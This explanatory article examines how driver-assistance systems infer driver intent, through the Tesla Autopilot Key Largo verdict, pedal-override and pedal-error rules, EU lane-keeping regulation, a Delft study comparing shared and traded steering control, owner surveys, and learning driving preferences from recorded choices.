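- **How it monitored the driver.** In three months, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", which disabled Autopilot for ignoring its warnings. He could restore it by putting the car into park and back into drive, and took 2.5 minutes on average to do so. The plaintiffs' engineer, Alan Moore, argued that a one-week suspension would have prevented the crash. Tesla called this speculation and pointed out that the car had detected McGee's hands on the wheel for the last 20 seconds.
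- **Why it didn't brake or warn.** The plaintiffs argued that a car that had detected the hazards should have reacted to them. Tesla replied that no car sold in 2019 could have avoided the crash at that speed, least of all with the driver pressing the accelerator.

Florida uses two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving that design out made the product unreasonably unsafe. The jury must also consider what was technically possible when the manufacturer built the car, not when the accident happened.

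Tesla relied on the pressed pedal under both tests. It argued that no ordinary consumer expects a car to stop "when the driver was telling it to 'go'", and that making cars brake more readily would create new dangers. Tesla also used the pedal to dispute causation, arguing that McGee was an aggressive driver who had overridden the safety features, and that better monitoring of complacent drivers would have made no difference to him.

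The plaintiffs argued that McGee had become complacent because he trusted Autopilot. One of their experts was Mary Cummings, a co-author of the tests of Tesla's warnings described earlier. In her view, McGee thought the car would make up for his inattention, so dropping a phone didn't seem serious. She conceded that he had not testified to this and that he might have been distracted without Autopilot. Like the car's software, the jury had to interpret McGee's pressing of the accelerator, but it had far more evidence about him.

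Both sides' cases had gaps. Moore acknowledged that he had never said conclusively that the emergency braking should have activated. The plaintiffs' experts accepted that disabling Autopilot would not have stopped McGee from accelerating. Tesla's claim that McGee was the sole cause did not explain why he had felt able to take his eyes off an unlit road for so long.

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla therefore owed about $243 million.

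Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the damages. It argued that evidence about other crashes, Musk's statements and Tesla's handling of the car's data had prejudiced the jury. It also argued that punitive damages require conduct comparable to manslaughter, and that any such damages should be no larger than its share of the compensation. It wanted that share cut to $23 million, which would have reduced the total to about $46 million.

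Judge Beth Bloom refused to set aside the verdict against Tesla. In a decision made public in February 2026, she wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

The case then went to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked it to uphold the verdict, arguing that the jury had heard enough evidence that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla urged the court to vacate the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, caused the collision (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The appeal was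 still pending on 9 November, the date of that report.

### What a verdict can establish about a design

A civil jury decides whether a claim is more likely true than not, based on the evidence the judge admits. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence for punitive damages. The verdict means these jurors found Tesla legally responsible for part of the harm. It doesn't show how the car would have behaved with another design.

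The 33% is the jury's judgement of Tesla's share of the blame. It doesn't mean that a different design would have prevented a third of such crashes, or that Tesla's design contributed a third of the force. We also can't tell from it how much the override mattered, because the jurors heard about road restrictions, driver monitoring and marketing too. A juror could have thought the accelerator rule entirely sensible and still blamed Tesla for letting McGee restore Autopilot so easily after each strikeout.

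One crash also can't show whether Autopilot makes driving safer on average. Tesla says that its features protect many careful drivers even if they embolden a few reckless ones. That may be true, but testing it would take data on many drivers. Even then, a manufacturer could reduce the average risk while leaving a danger that it could have removed cheaply.

Organisations on both sides of the appeal are more interested in how the verdict will affect future designs. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups told the court that it could stifle innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both effects are plausible, since a manufacturer worried about liability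 might add an audible warning to the override or withdraw a useful feature.

### What drivers expect after they intervene

A survey suggests that other drivers shared McGee's belief that the car would still protect him, although the survey had no questions about emergency braking.

In *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024) asked 838 people, most of them in the United States and the United Kingdom, to imagine pressing the brake, turning the wheel or pressing the accelerator while driving a partially automated car. The respondents said whether the driver or the car would then be mainly responsible for steering, distance and speed. The researchers also used owners' manuals to compare the rules for these interventions in cars from nine brands.

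| The driver | Expected the driver to steer | Expected the driver to control distance | Expected the driver to control speed | Rules in the nine brands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| presses the brake | 77% | 85% | 87% | Cruise control switches off in all nine, lane keeping in five |
| turns the wheel | 94% | 47% | 46% | Cruise control stays on in all nine; lane keeping switches off in five |
| presses the accelerator | 44% | 73% | 86% | Cruise control stays on in about half; in the others a long press switches it off |

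Of the respondents, 27% expected the car to keep controlling the distance to other vehicles after the driver pressed the accelerator. This expectation is the closest to McGee's belief. If his dashboard message was accurate, a driver who expected this would have been wrong while the pedal was down.

Drivers who wrongly think they have taken over may be surprised when the car keeps controlling its speed, as about half would be after turning the wheel. Thinking the car is still doing something it has stopped doing is usually worse. After pressing the brake, 23% expected the car to keep steering, but in five of the nine brands it would not, so nobody might be steering.

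On average, under 3% of respondents chose "I don't know", so most gave a definite answer even where opinion was evenly split. Experience with one car doesn't reliably carry over to another either, since a driver may apply one brand's rules to a different brand. Kim and colleagues recommend consistent rules across brands and clearer information about who is responsible for what.

The percentages are less precise than they look. Only 229 respondents had used both adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, and the question didn't distinguish between while the driver is pressing the accelerator and after the driver releases it. In a car like McGee's, the driver controls the speed while pressing the accelerator and the cruise control resumes afterwards, so both answers could be correct.

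Brands that use the long-press rule treat a short press of the accelerator as a temporary request for speed, and end cruise control after a long one. If the driver then lifted their foot to reach for a phone, the car would slow down instead of resuming its set speed. The rule wouldn't help if the driver's foot stayed on the accelerator.

More automation may make the confusion worse. The researchers asked the same questions about Level 3 cars, which drive themselves in some conditions and prompt the driver to take over when necessary. Only 41% of respondents expected to be steering after pressing the accelerator in a Level 3 car, and 40% said they wouldn't keep their hands on the wheel, whereas more than 99% said they would in the partially automated car. But when the Level 3 car prompted them to take over, over 90% understood that they were responsible for speed, distance and steering.

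### When a hard press may be a mistake

McGee meant to press the accelerator and left his foot on it, but other drivers press it when they mean to brake, often while parking. As the car surges forward, a frightened driver may press harder, and under a simple override rule, pressing harder counts as a stronger command to accelerate.

Some cars treat such a press as a possible mistake. In November 2024, the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted a standard for systems that do this, Regulation No 175 on acceleration control for pedal error. In its test, the car stands still 1 or 1.5 metres from an obstacle and the driver presses the accelerator all the way down. The car must either avoid the obstacle or hit it at no more than 8 km/h and at least 30% more slowly than it would without the system. Japan, where crashes by elderly drivers had drawn attention to the problem, plans to require such systems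 in new models with automatic transmission from September 2028.

The standard requires fairly little. A car that accelerates at 3 metres per second squared reaches about 11 km/h in 1.5 metres, and the system can pass by reducing that to a little under 8. But withholding power afterwards matters more than this small reduction in speed, because a car that continued at full throttle could go through a shop window.

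The systems separate error from intent mainly by intervening in situations where almost nobody would press the accelerator so hard on purpose. A driver stopped a metre from a wall has no ordinary reason to floor it, but an overtaking driver does, and cutting the power then could leave the car on the wrong side of the road. Even near an obstacle, a driver may need to accelerate hard, for example to break through the barrier when trapped on a level crossing.

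A mistaken press of the accelerator is harder to recognise when there is no obstacle. Toyota sells a system in Japan that limits sudden acceleration at low speed even when the road is open. To avoid interfering with deliberate acceleration, the system does not suppress it when the indicator is on, which suggests a planned turn or overtaking manoeuvre, or when the driver has just released the brake and so has probably found the right pedal.

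Evidence on the effect of these systems is encouraging but limited. In 2017 Toyota reported that its obstacle-based system had reduced parking accidents caused by pedal errors by about 70%, based on some 2,500 insured accidents in three models. Toyota compared cars with and without the equipment rather than running a randomised trial, and buyers who choose safety equipment may drive more carefully. The result also concerns parking, where an unnecessary intervention delays the driver by a few seconds.

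None of these systems would likely have intervened at Key Largo. They respond to a sudden, deep press at low speed, whereas McGee pressed lightly and steadily at 62 mph, much as any driver does to go a little faster than the cruise control allows. His foot didn't move as the end of the road approached, which was the sign that something was wrong. A car can detect that only if it compares the pedal position with the road ahead.

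## Lane-keeping assistance that resists deliberate steering

Lane-keeping assistance uses a camera to follow the lane markings, and if the car is about to leave its lane, the system warns the driver or steers the car back. Unlike lane centring, which steers all the time, it stays passive until the car nears a line. It can save a driver who has nodded off, but a driver who means to cross the line has to steer against it.

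*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/646* (2021) sets the technical rules for emergency lane-keeping systems in new cars and vans. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Emergency Lane Keeping Systems (ELKS)* (2025), a UN counterpart, Regulation No 178, carries over the European text and took effect on 11 January 2026.

### How the software infers that a departure is unintended

Under the European rule, the system should correct the car's path only when the driver is leaving the lane unintentionally. No sensor measures that, so the software works from proxies, roughly as follows:

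1. The camera detects a line and measures how far the nearest tyre is from it.
2. The software predicts when the tyre will cross. If the tyre is 60 cm from the line and the car is moving sideways at 0.4 metres per second, it will cross in 1.5 seconds.
3. The software checks for signs that the driver means to cross. *Emergency Lane Keeping*, a technical explainer, lists the indicator as one of these signs. Force on the steering wheel can be another.
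4. If it finds no such sign, the system warns the driver, steers back or brakes individual wheels to turn the car.

Manufacturers choose which signs of intention to use. They must give the approval authority's technical service a list of them, with limit values where possible. The regulation does specify when the system must at least be able to act:

| | Warning | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the car | 65 to 130 km/h | 70 to 130 km/h |
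| Lane markings | Solid or dashed | Solid |
| Sideways speed | 0.1 to 0.5 m/s | 0.2 to 0.5 m/s, or 0.2 to 0.3 m/s above 100 km/h |
| Furthest the car may cross the line | 30 cm | 30 cm |

The system only has to warn drivers at dashed lines, because they may legally cross them and the European Commission considered it particularly difficult for current technology to tell whether they mean to. The Commission worried that unnecessary corrections would lead drivers to switch the system off. The type of line is therefore another proxy for intention, since drivers are less likely to cross a solid line on purpose.

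In the official test of the correction, the car travels at 72 km/h, follows a very gentle curve towards a solid line and then drifts with no force on the steering wheel, for example because the driver has let go. It passes if it goes no more than 30 cm over the line. The test is a good imitation of a driver who has fallen asleep, but none of the driving tests measures how often the system corrects a driver who is leaving the lane on purpose. The regulation requires manufacturers to minimise such corrections but sets no maximum rate.

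### A driver who makes room for a cyclist

A driver is travelling at 80 km/h on a rural road with a solid centre line and sees a cyclist ahead. The law here lets drivers cross the line to pass a slow cyclist. The road is otherwise empty, so the driver doesn't indicate. The car's tyres are 60 cm from the line, and the driver wants them 40 cm beyond it. Moving over gently, at 0.4 metres per second, takes two and a half seconds.

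A driver steers gently towards a solid line to give a cyclist more room. Shortly before the tyres reach the line, the lane-keeping software turns the steering wheel back towards the cyclist. It has detected the solid line, a slow sideways movement, an inactive indicator and very little force on the wheel, and it treats the movement as drift. The driver, who was watching the cyclist, now has to push against the wheel. The car passes too close if the driver reacts slowly, and may swerve across the road when the resistance stops if the driver pushes too hard.

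This driver is invented, but the regulation requires a correction for movements in this range unless the software detects that they are deliberate. A driver who swerved around the cyclist at 1 metre per second would be outside that range, and a manufacturer could treat that speed as a sign of intention. The software may therefore be more likely to resist a careful driver who moves over early and smoothly than one who swerves at the last moment.

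The regulation requires that drivers be able to override the correction with no more than 50 newtons of force at the steering wheel, about the weight of a 5 kg bag of potatoes, and the car must not suddenly lose steering support afterwards. Most people can manage that force, though on an ordinary wheel it is about 50 times what switched off the automation in the Delft experiment's traded control. Manufacturers may set a lower limit, which suits the driver passing the cyclist but also makes it easier for a sleeping driver's arm to cancel a correction by accident.

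### The indicator as a sign of intention

Drivers use the indicator to inform other road users, so they may not signal when changing lanes on an empty road. The software, however, treats an inactive indicator as evidence that the driver doesn't intend to leave the lane. The opposite error can occur when a driver forgets to cancel the indicator after joining a motorway. If the driver then becomes drowsy and drifts out of the lane, the system may not correct the steering.

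Indicating every time would take almost no effort and would prevent the conflict with the cyclist. It might also occasionally help someone the driver hadn't noticed. But a driver who moves over half a metre to avoid a pothole would be signalling a lane change that isn't going to happen, which could confuse anyone behind.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that drivers on a rural road cross a line 1,000 times while the system is on, 960 times deliberately and 40 times by drifting. They indicate in 75% of the deliberate crossings and in none of the drifts. Software that relied on the indicator alone would correct 240 deliberate crossings and 40 drifts, so six out of seven corrections would be unwanted.

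Suppose the software also withholds the correction when the driver turns the wheel firmly, as drivers do in 90% of the 240 deliberate crossings and 10% of the drifts.

| The software withholds a correction if | Unwanted corrections | Drifts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| the indicator is on | 240 | 40 of 40 |
| the indicator is on or the driver steers firmly | 24 | 36 of 40 |

Adding steering force removes nine-tenths of the unwanted corrections but misses four drifts, any of which could kill someone. If every driver kept the system on, the indicator-only version might well be safer, because a missed drift is much worse than an unwanted correction. But if 30% of drivers switched off the indicator-only version and 10% switched off the more tolerant one, the indicator-only version would correct 28 drifts and the other about 32, assuming those drivers are as likely to drift as anyone else. The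 European Commission's reasoning about dashed lines is similar, since a system that intervenes less can protect more people if they leave it on.

The driver passing the cyclist steers gently and would still be among the 24. A camera that detects the cyclist would help more, because few drivers drift towards the centre line by accident just as they reach a cyclist. The system would still have to intervene if the driver was moving into the path of a lorry.

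Under the regulation, whether repeated corrections require a warning also depends on the driver's steering. If the system corrects the car twice within three minutes and the driver doesn't steer during the correction, it must sound a warning, and the warning must last at least 10 seconds longer the third time. A driver who needs repeated corrections and doesn't steer during them may well be asleep or ill. The rule doesn't require the warning if the driver steers, since that driver is at least awake.

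### Safety benefits and drivers who switch it off

The evidence that lane-keeping assistance prevents crashes is modest. In *System limitation experiences by Swedish drivers using ACC and LKA*, Klingegård and Larsson cite research in which cars with lane-keeping assistance were 9% less likely to run off the road. It found no significant effect on head-on crashes or on sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction.

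The system may reduce risk by more than 9% while it is on, because the 9% figure may include cars that had it switched off. If it was on for 60% of the driving, it would have to reduce the risk by 15% during that time to produce a 9% reduction overall. This assumes that drivers who leave it on are no more careful than the others.

Many drivers leave lane-keeping assistance off. In Klingegård and Larsson's March 2021 survey of Swedish drivers, 28% of the 636 who had it didn't use it, compared with 10% of those who had adaptive cruise control. Among the 461 who used it, 57% said they activated it always or often, compared with 84% for adaptive cruise control. About 45% of these 461 users said they at least sometimes turned it off because it made driving worse.

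When asked which situations had forced them to turn the system off although they wanted to use it, 48% of users named the weather and 45% named glare, both of which can limit what the camera sees. The car's position in the lane and complex traffic each came up in 27% of answers. Only 8% felt comfortable using the system near roadworks. Among drivers who had experienced no such limitations, 48% said they had never turned the system off for making driving worse, compared with 23% of the others.

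The survey had no question about how often the system had resisted deliberate steering, so it can't be used to estimate how common cases like the cyclist's are. An insurer recruited the respondents through a Facebook advertisement, 87% of the lane-keeping users were men, and most described themselves as early adopters of technology. Less enthusiastic drivers may switch the system off more often. The survey also predates the European rule that the system must come back on each time the driver starts the car and must take at least two deliberate actions to switch off fully. Under the rule, silencing the system's warning sounds must be easier than switching it off.

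Dutch testers describe unwanted corrections that look more like the cyclist example. According to Autovisie's *Dodelijk ongeluk mogelijk veroorzaakt door Lane Assist* (2026), lane assistance can pull unexpectedly at the wheel where markings are poor. It also has trouble on Dutch peak-hour lanes, which are open to traffic only at busy times. Near slip roads, solid white lines run diagonally across these lanes, and drivers are allowed to cross them while the lane is open. The systems often treat this permitted crossing as leaving the lane.

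The article's headline links lane assistance to a crash near Timișoara, Romania, in January 2026 that killed seven people in a minibus. Jurnalul's *Accident rutier mortal pe DN6* reports that prosecutors found no evidence for that link, and that the driver's blood tested positive for alcohol, cannabis and cocaine. The crash is therefore not evidence that lane-keeping assistance overpowers drivers.

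The benefit is also uncertain for systems that steer more of the time. Auto Review's *Deze rijhulpsystemen werken echt* reports the views of experts at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the American research body that rated partial automation. They consider the benefit of adaptive cruise control and lane assistance unclear, because drivers tend to do other things while using them. By contrast, they say that automatic emergency braking combined with a collision warning reduces rear-end crashes by about 50%.

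### Drivers and a motor on the same wheel

In the Delft simulator experiment, participants had to leave their lane repeatedly to overtake while a motor pulled towards a different path. They faced a similar problem to the driver passing the cyclist, but the automation steered continuously instead of only when the car reached a line, so it was closer to lane centring than to an emergency correction.

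George and colleagues gave each participant a virtual-reality headset and a motorised steering wheel but no control over the pedals. Nine vehicles travelled in the same direction as the participant's car but 10 km/h slower, at 40 km/h, and five more came the other way. Each participant practised, then did one manual drive and eight automated drives of about 103 seconds, four in each mode, in random order.

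The silent failure in each automated drive endangered one of two motorcyclists, and the researchers varied where that motorcyclist appeared. They had told participants that the automation was still in development and could cause a collision, and that participants needed to intervene when it behaved unsafely.

They expected shared control, in which driver and motor turned the wheel together, to go better than traded control, in which a light force from the driver switched the motor off. On several measures it did:

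| Measure | Shared control compared with traded control | Difference, in standard deviations | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | Shorter | 1.33 | < 0.001 |
| Driver's greatest steering force | Lower | 0.57 | < 0.001 |
| Number of takeovers | Higher | 1.37 | < 0.001 |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist | Longer | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Conflict between driver and motor | No detectable difference | 0.10 | 0.42 |

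The difference in reaction time is large, but the researchers had to measure reactions differently in the two modes. A reaction began when the driver's force opposed the motor's in shared control, and when the motor lost its authority in traded control. The researchers used the same two definitions to count takeovers, so a driver in shared control could register many takeovers by repeatedly pushing against the motor without ever steering alone. The smaller steering forces and longer times to collision also favour shared control, and they don't depend on these definitions.

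The researchers had predicted less conflict in shared control than in traded control, but didn't find it. They averaged conflict over the whole drive, so frequent gentle disagreements in shared control may have added up to about as much as rarer, sharper ones in traded control. With only 24 people, the experiment could also have missed a modest difference.

### Feeling understood

Of 15 predicted links between driving measures and ratings, the data confirmed only the one between conflict and feeling misunderstood (slope −0.34, p = 0.001). Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the result would also pass a stricter threshold of 0.05/15, or about 0.003, which accounts for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 15 independent tests have a 54% chance of producing at least one false positive if no real links exist.

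George and colleagues expected people who reacted quickly to feel more in control, but slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of sufficient control (slope 0.24, p = 0.014). This result would not meet the stricter threshold. If the association is real, they suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, and that drivers may feel more in control when they make a big correction than a small one. They point out that complacency, in which people who feel in control pay less attention, does not easily explain the result, because shared control produced both faster reactions and higher ratings for control.

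Customer ratings can mislead manufacturers about safety. A driver who narrowly misses a motorcyclist by turning the wheel sharply may report excellent control, even though a driver who reacted earlier was safer.

In the exploratory analysis, participants rated shared control higher for having enough control, understanding the car, working together with it, safety and trust. But their ratings of whether the car understood them didn't clearly differ between the modes. They felt responsible for the driving in both.

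Their written comments help explain the ratings. One participant felt misunderstood when the car returned to its lane too early and nearly caused a crash. Others complained of forces that opposed their intentions, in both modes, or of the effort of readjusting after an abrupt takeover. Several valued being able to override the car easily. One felt understood when the car offered little steering resistance, and another when it handed over control immediately.

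Steering force also affected how responsible people felt. One participant who felt forced into certain moves in shared control felt less responsible for them. Another felt less responsible in traded control while physically disengaged from the wheel. Some said their distrust of the system made them feel more responsible. Two researchers coded these comments separately, agreed on only 38 of 57 factors, and settled the rest by discussion, so the broad themes are more reliable than any exact count.

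The automation's path and settings were fixed, so it did not infer what any driver intended. Drivers' ratings therefore reflect how well the path and the forces happened to match what they wanted. A manufacturer could raise such ratings by reducing the motor's force, without making the car better at recognising a driver's intentions or at meeting the tracking condition.

Several features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to real roads. The failures occurred in all eight automated drives, so participants had good reason to watch for them, unlike someone whose car has steered perfectly for months. Participants were in no physical danger, drove for only about 14 minutes, and in many cases had little experience of automated cars. The researchers also chose simple versions of both modes. A commercial car with traded control might sound a warning when handing over, and a better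 shared-control system could adapt its path to the driver.

The researchers also set up every case so that the human was right and the car was wrong. A system that helps a driver resist a bad path may work less well when the driver is mistaken, for example when pulling out towards a car in the blind spot. George and colleagues name this as a subject for future research.

### What owners think happens when they steer

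Partially automated cars on the road already differ in how they respond to steering. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues surveyed 1,260 American owners for the IIHS between August 2023 and March 2024 (*Design intent gets lost in translation*, 2024). At the time, lane centring in the Ford and Nissan systems stayed on when the driver steered within the lane, which the researchers call cooperative steering. In Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise, it switched off. Super Cruise resumed only after the driver had re-centred the car and the system could detect the lane lines.

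The owners watched a video of a driver moving gently from one side of a lane to the other and back, then said how their own car would respond. Most owners of all four makes thought lane centring would stay on, and only a small minority thought it would switch off completely. Two of the designs did the opposite of the other two, but the four groups gave similar answers. The Ford owners were somewhat more accurate.

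For a Tesla or General Motors owner, that mistake could be dangerous. Someone who steers around a pothole and then relaxes may expect the car to keep itself in the lane. The finding can be reconciled with the survey by Kim and colleagues, in which 94% of people expected the driver to be steering after turning the wheel. That survey asked who would be mainly responsible, and a driver can expect to be in charge while still counting on some help.

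Mueller and colleagues also showed owners videos of their make of car overtaking a pickup truck with a trailer on a motorway. In the most hazardous version, the truck had just been swerving in and out of its lane. The table shows what owners said they would do if they let the system overtake:

| Make | Lane centring when the driver steers | Would steer to one side of the lane | Would have no hands on the wheel |
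|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Switches off | 33% | 9% |
| General Motors | Switches off | 33% | 11% |
| Ford | Stays on | 44% | 7% |
| Nissan | Stays on | 41% | 3% |

The researchers found that owners of the cooperative systems were 29% more likely to steer to one side (95% confidence interval 12% to 46%), after adjusting for what owners said they would do without automation. They were also 48% less likely to drive hands-free, after adjusting for how often people usually did so. On an empty road, there was no clear difference in hands-free driving.

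These results fit the idea that a car that tolerates steering encourages it, even if the owner can't describe how the system works. But people chose which make to buy, and Nissan buyers may differ from Tesla buyers in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The answers are also intentions that people reported after watching a video, and they may act differently on the road. For example, someone who would like to keep both hands on the wheel beside a swerving trailer may be holding a coffee when it happens.

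A system that stays on while the driver steers isn't necessarily cooperative. Some resist so strongly that drivers complain of "fighting" them. The survey didn't measure this resistance.

### The debate between shared and traded control

*Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) is based on ten years of classroom debates. In it, one author defends haptic shared control and another defends traded control. The paper traces the distinction to work by Sheridan and Verplank in 1978. A single car can combine the two. When a motor guides the wheel and adaptive cruise control is on, the driver shares control of the steering and trades control of the speed.

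One argument for sharing the steering is that people who only supervise may stop noticing what is around them or which functions are on, lose their skills, and rely on the automation too much or reject it. People who keep steering alongside the motor can feel a wrong turn through the wheel before they could see it, and they don't have to reach for the wheel to correct it. Mueller and colleagues cite several studies in which people steered sooner, and with smaller adjustments, if their hands were already on the wheel.

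This argument is strong when the automation fails silently, as it did at Mountain View and in the Delft experiment, because the driver doesn't have to wait for a warning that the software can't give. A consumer test also treated the lack of shared control as a fault. Euro NCAP gave Tesla's system a mediocre overall rating in 2020 despite its good technical performance, according to Consumentenbond's *Kwaliteit rijhulpsystemen wisselend* (2020). One complaint was that Autopilot switched itself off when the driver steered around an object, with no intermediate mode between automated driving and driving alone.

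The case for trading control is that only one side steers at a time, so the driver and the automation can't steer against each other. If the driver passing the cyclist could take over completely with a light touch, the car would not push back. Trading also lets the automation act fully when it is better than the driver. De Winter and colleagues class automatic emergency braking as traded control, because it takes over the brakes when time is short. It reduces rear-end crashes by far more than the 9% by which lane-keeping assistance, which shares the steering with the driver, reduces run-off-road crashes.

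That comparison makes trading look somewhat better than it should, because the driver's intention is easier to infer in emergency braking. Hardly anyone intends to hit the car in front, whereas drivers cross lane markings on purpose every day. But defenders of trading can cite earlier work by de Winter and Dodou, who found that shared control improved performance only slightly compared with manual driving. Abbink and colleagues have replied that the purpose of shared control is to keep people involved and able to catch errors, rather than to make them drive better.

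Both sides' arguments also depend on how drivers behave. Supporters of trading say switching lane centring off when the driver steers avoids confusion about which functions are on. The owners' survey gives this little support, because most owners of cars that do this thought lane centring stayed on. Sharing requires drivers who are willing to steer, but 66% to 76% of owners, depending on the make, preferred to let the system handle things, and fewer than a fifth wanted to be involved. Steering support can also change other aspects of driving, as when it led drivers to speed.

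There is little direct evidence to settle the matter. De Winter and colleagues found only a few studies that compared shared and traded control, although they mention a review that found 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take over from automation in traded control. The Delft experiment is a small but useful addition.

The three authors eventually agree that trading control works better in simple environments and sharing it works better in moderately complex ones. On an empty motorway, a driver has almost nothing to add to the steering, and holding the wheel for hours to make tiny adjustments would be tedious. A driver has more to contribute on a rural road with cyclists and bends, because the automation handles most of it but will sometimes choose a path that the driver has good reason to reject.

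How strongly and how long the motor resists may matter more to the driver passing the cyclist than which mode the car uses. Mueller and colleagues describe systems that resist strongly at first but quickly give way if the driver keeps turning the wheel. A sleeping driver wouldn't keep turning, so the correction would continue. The driver passing the cyclist would feel a brief push. If it stopped the car's sideways movement for half a second, the car would then be 20 cm closer to the cyclist than the driver had planned, but the driver could still finish moving over.

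## Learning a driving style from someone who would prefer another

A driver who follows other cars closely on the way to work buys a car whose software learns from its owner. After a month, the adaptive cruise control keeps the same short gap, and the driver spends the commute with a foot hovering over the brake. The software measured the gap accurately but wrongly treated it as the gap the driver wanted the car to keep.

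The driver in this example is invented, but researchers often assume that people want an automated car to drive as they do. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE*, a method for adjusting how an automated car drives, expect users to want a style close to their own habits. If they are wrong, a car that has learned the wrong following distance will keep it on every trip, whereas lane-keeping software that misreads one manoeuvre pushes against the driver for only a second or two.

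### From choices to rewards

The maze simulations by Rane and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a walker's preferred goal from a path. To apply it to driving, a designer first picks some measurable features and assumes that the driver's reward is a weighted sum of them:

R(ζ) = w₁ × speed(ζ) + w₂ × gap(ζ) + w₃ × jerk(ζ)

Here ζ is a stretch of driving, such as half a minute behind a lorry, and R(ζ) is its value to the driver. Speed and gap are averages over that stretch, with the gap in seconds. Jerk is how quickly the acceleration changes. Each weight w is the value of one more unit of its feature, so a driver who dislikes jolts has a negative w₃.

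The software also needs a rule that connects rewards to choices, since people don't always pick what they like best. The usual rule makes the probability of a choice proportional to the exponential of its reward:

P(ζ) ∝ exp(β × R(ζ))

The parameter β ≥ 0 measures how consistently the driver picks the better option. At β = 0 the driver chooses at random, and at a very high β the driver almost always takes the option with the highest reward. Learning means finding the weights that make the recorded driving most probable.

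Suppose a driver can follow at one second or two, which is 28 or 56 metres at 100 km/h, with the same speed and jerk either way. The driver picks the short gap 80% of the time. Dividing one probability by the other gives

exp(β × (R_short − R_long)) = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4

R_short − R_long = ln 4 / β ≈ 1.39 / β

The data determine only the product of β, which measures how consistently the driver chooses, and the difference in reward between the options. A driver who cares a lot but chooses erratically therefore looks the same as one who cares a little and chooses consistently.

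Because the only difference is one second in the gap, w₂ is −1.39/β. The formula also applies to gaps the driver never tried. It predicts that this driver would choose half a second over one second two times in three, which would be dangerous to act on. A designer can prevent this by setting a minimum gap, or by using a feature that measures how far the gap is from a preferred value instead of the gap itself.

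### A driver who was late for work

Now suppose the driver was late for work on every recorded day. On other days, the same driver picks the long gap 80% of the time, so the true difference in reward on those days is −1.39/β, the same size as the car's estimate but with the opposite sign. On a Sunday outing, the car therefore keeps the short gap, which its driver would choose 20% of the time.

If the driver was late on half the recorded days, they chose the short gap 50% of the time, and the estimated difference is ln 1, or zero. The car treats the driver as indifferent, although the driver has a clear preference every day. Recording a thousand more commutes would only narrow the uncertainty around zero.

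The designer could add a term for lateness, w₄ × L × gap, where L is 1 on late days and 0 on others. Fitting the same choices then gives w₂ = 1.39/β and w₄ = −2.77/β, and these weights describe both kinds of day correctly. The software would need a way to detect when the driver is late, perhaps from a calendar or the departure time.

The car might still give the weight to the wrong feature. A driver who is running late may want only to go faster, and the gap to the car ahead may shrink because the driver keeps catching up with slower cars. If speed and gap always changed together, the recordings can't show which of them mattered to the driver. A car that gave all the weight to the gap would tailgate without arriving any sooner.

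In *Toward Shared Control Between Automated Vehicles and Users*, Terken and Pfleging (2020) doubt that a car can learn such situational preferences by watching its driver. One of their cases is a driver who left in good time, got stuck in traffic and now wants to speed up to make an appointment. They would let the driver tell the car to go faster, even above the speed limit. That would satisfy the driver's reasons for the trip but not the moral reason to obey the law, so it wouldn't clearly meet the tracking condition.

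Within the limit, though, a request has an advantage over a recording because it can apply to one trip without changing the driver's profile. The driving model in *Drive My Way* (2026) similarly separates a person's long-term preferences, which it learns, from short-term instructions to drive conservatively, neutrally or aggressively.

### Do people want a car that drives like them?

Even a perfect record of someone's ordinary driving would teach the software the wrong style if that person preferred a different one as a passenger. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2018), Basu, Yang and colleagues tested whether people have such a preference, in an experiment first presented in 2017.

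Fifteen students, most aged 18 to 24, drove a 9.6-mile route in a simulator. In a later session they rode as passengers through some of the same situations, grouped into four tasks. For each task they experienced four styles: their own recorded driving, an aggressive style, a defensive one and another participant's driving. The researchers changed the scenery, shuffled the order and smoothed the recordings so that participants wouldn't recognise their own driving. One person in a pilot had recognised theirs from a stop caused by the simulator's stiff brake.

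Participants rated how much they would like each style for everyday use and how similar it was to their own driving. The researchers scored each style's defensiveness using features such as the gap to the car ahead, the braking distance before a junction and the speed in turns.

On average, participants preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012), but they thought they were choosing their own. On each task, 80% to 93% preferred the style they considered closest to how they drove, and the defensiveness of their preferred and perceived styles correlated at 0.86. Between 46% and 67% misidentified their own style. The style they thought was theirs correlated with their real one at 0.40, so they had only a rough idea of how they drove.

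The result is less general than the paper's title suggests. Nine of the 15 participants preferred a different style from their own on at least one of the four tasks. The other six apparently liked their own style at least as much as any other on every task. The difference between participants' preferred style and their own was significant in only two tasks, a lane change with a fast car approaching from behind and a left turn at traffic lights. In another lane-change task, the average choice was more aggressive than the participants' own driving. One participant said their own recording left "a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

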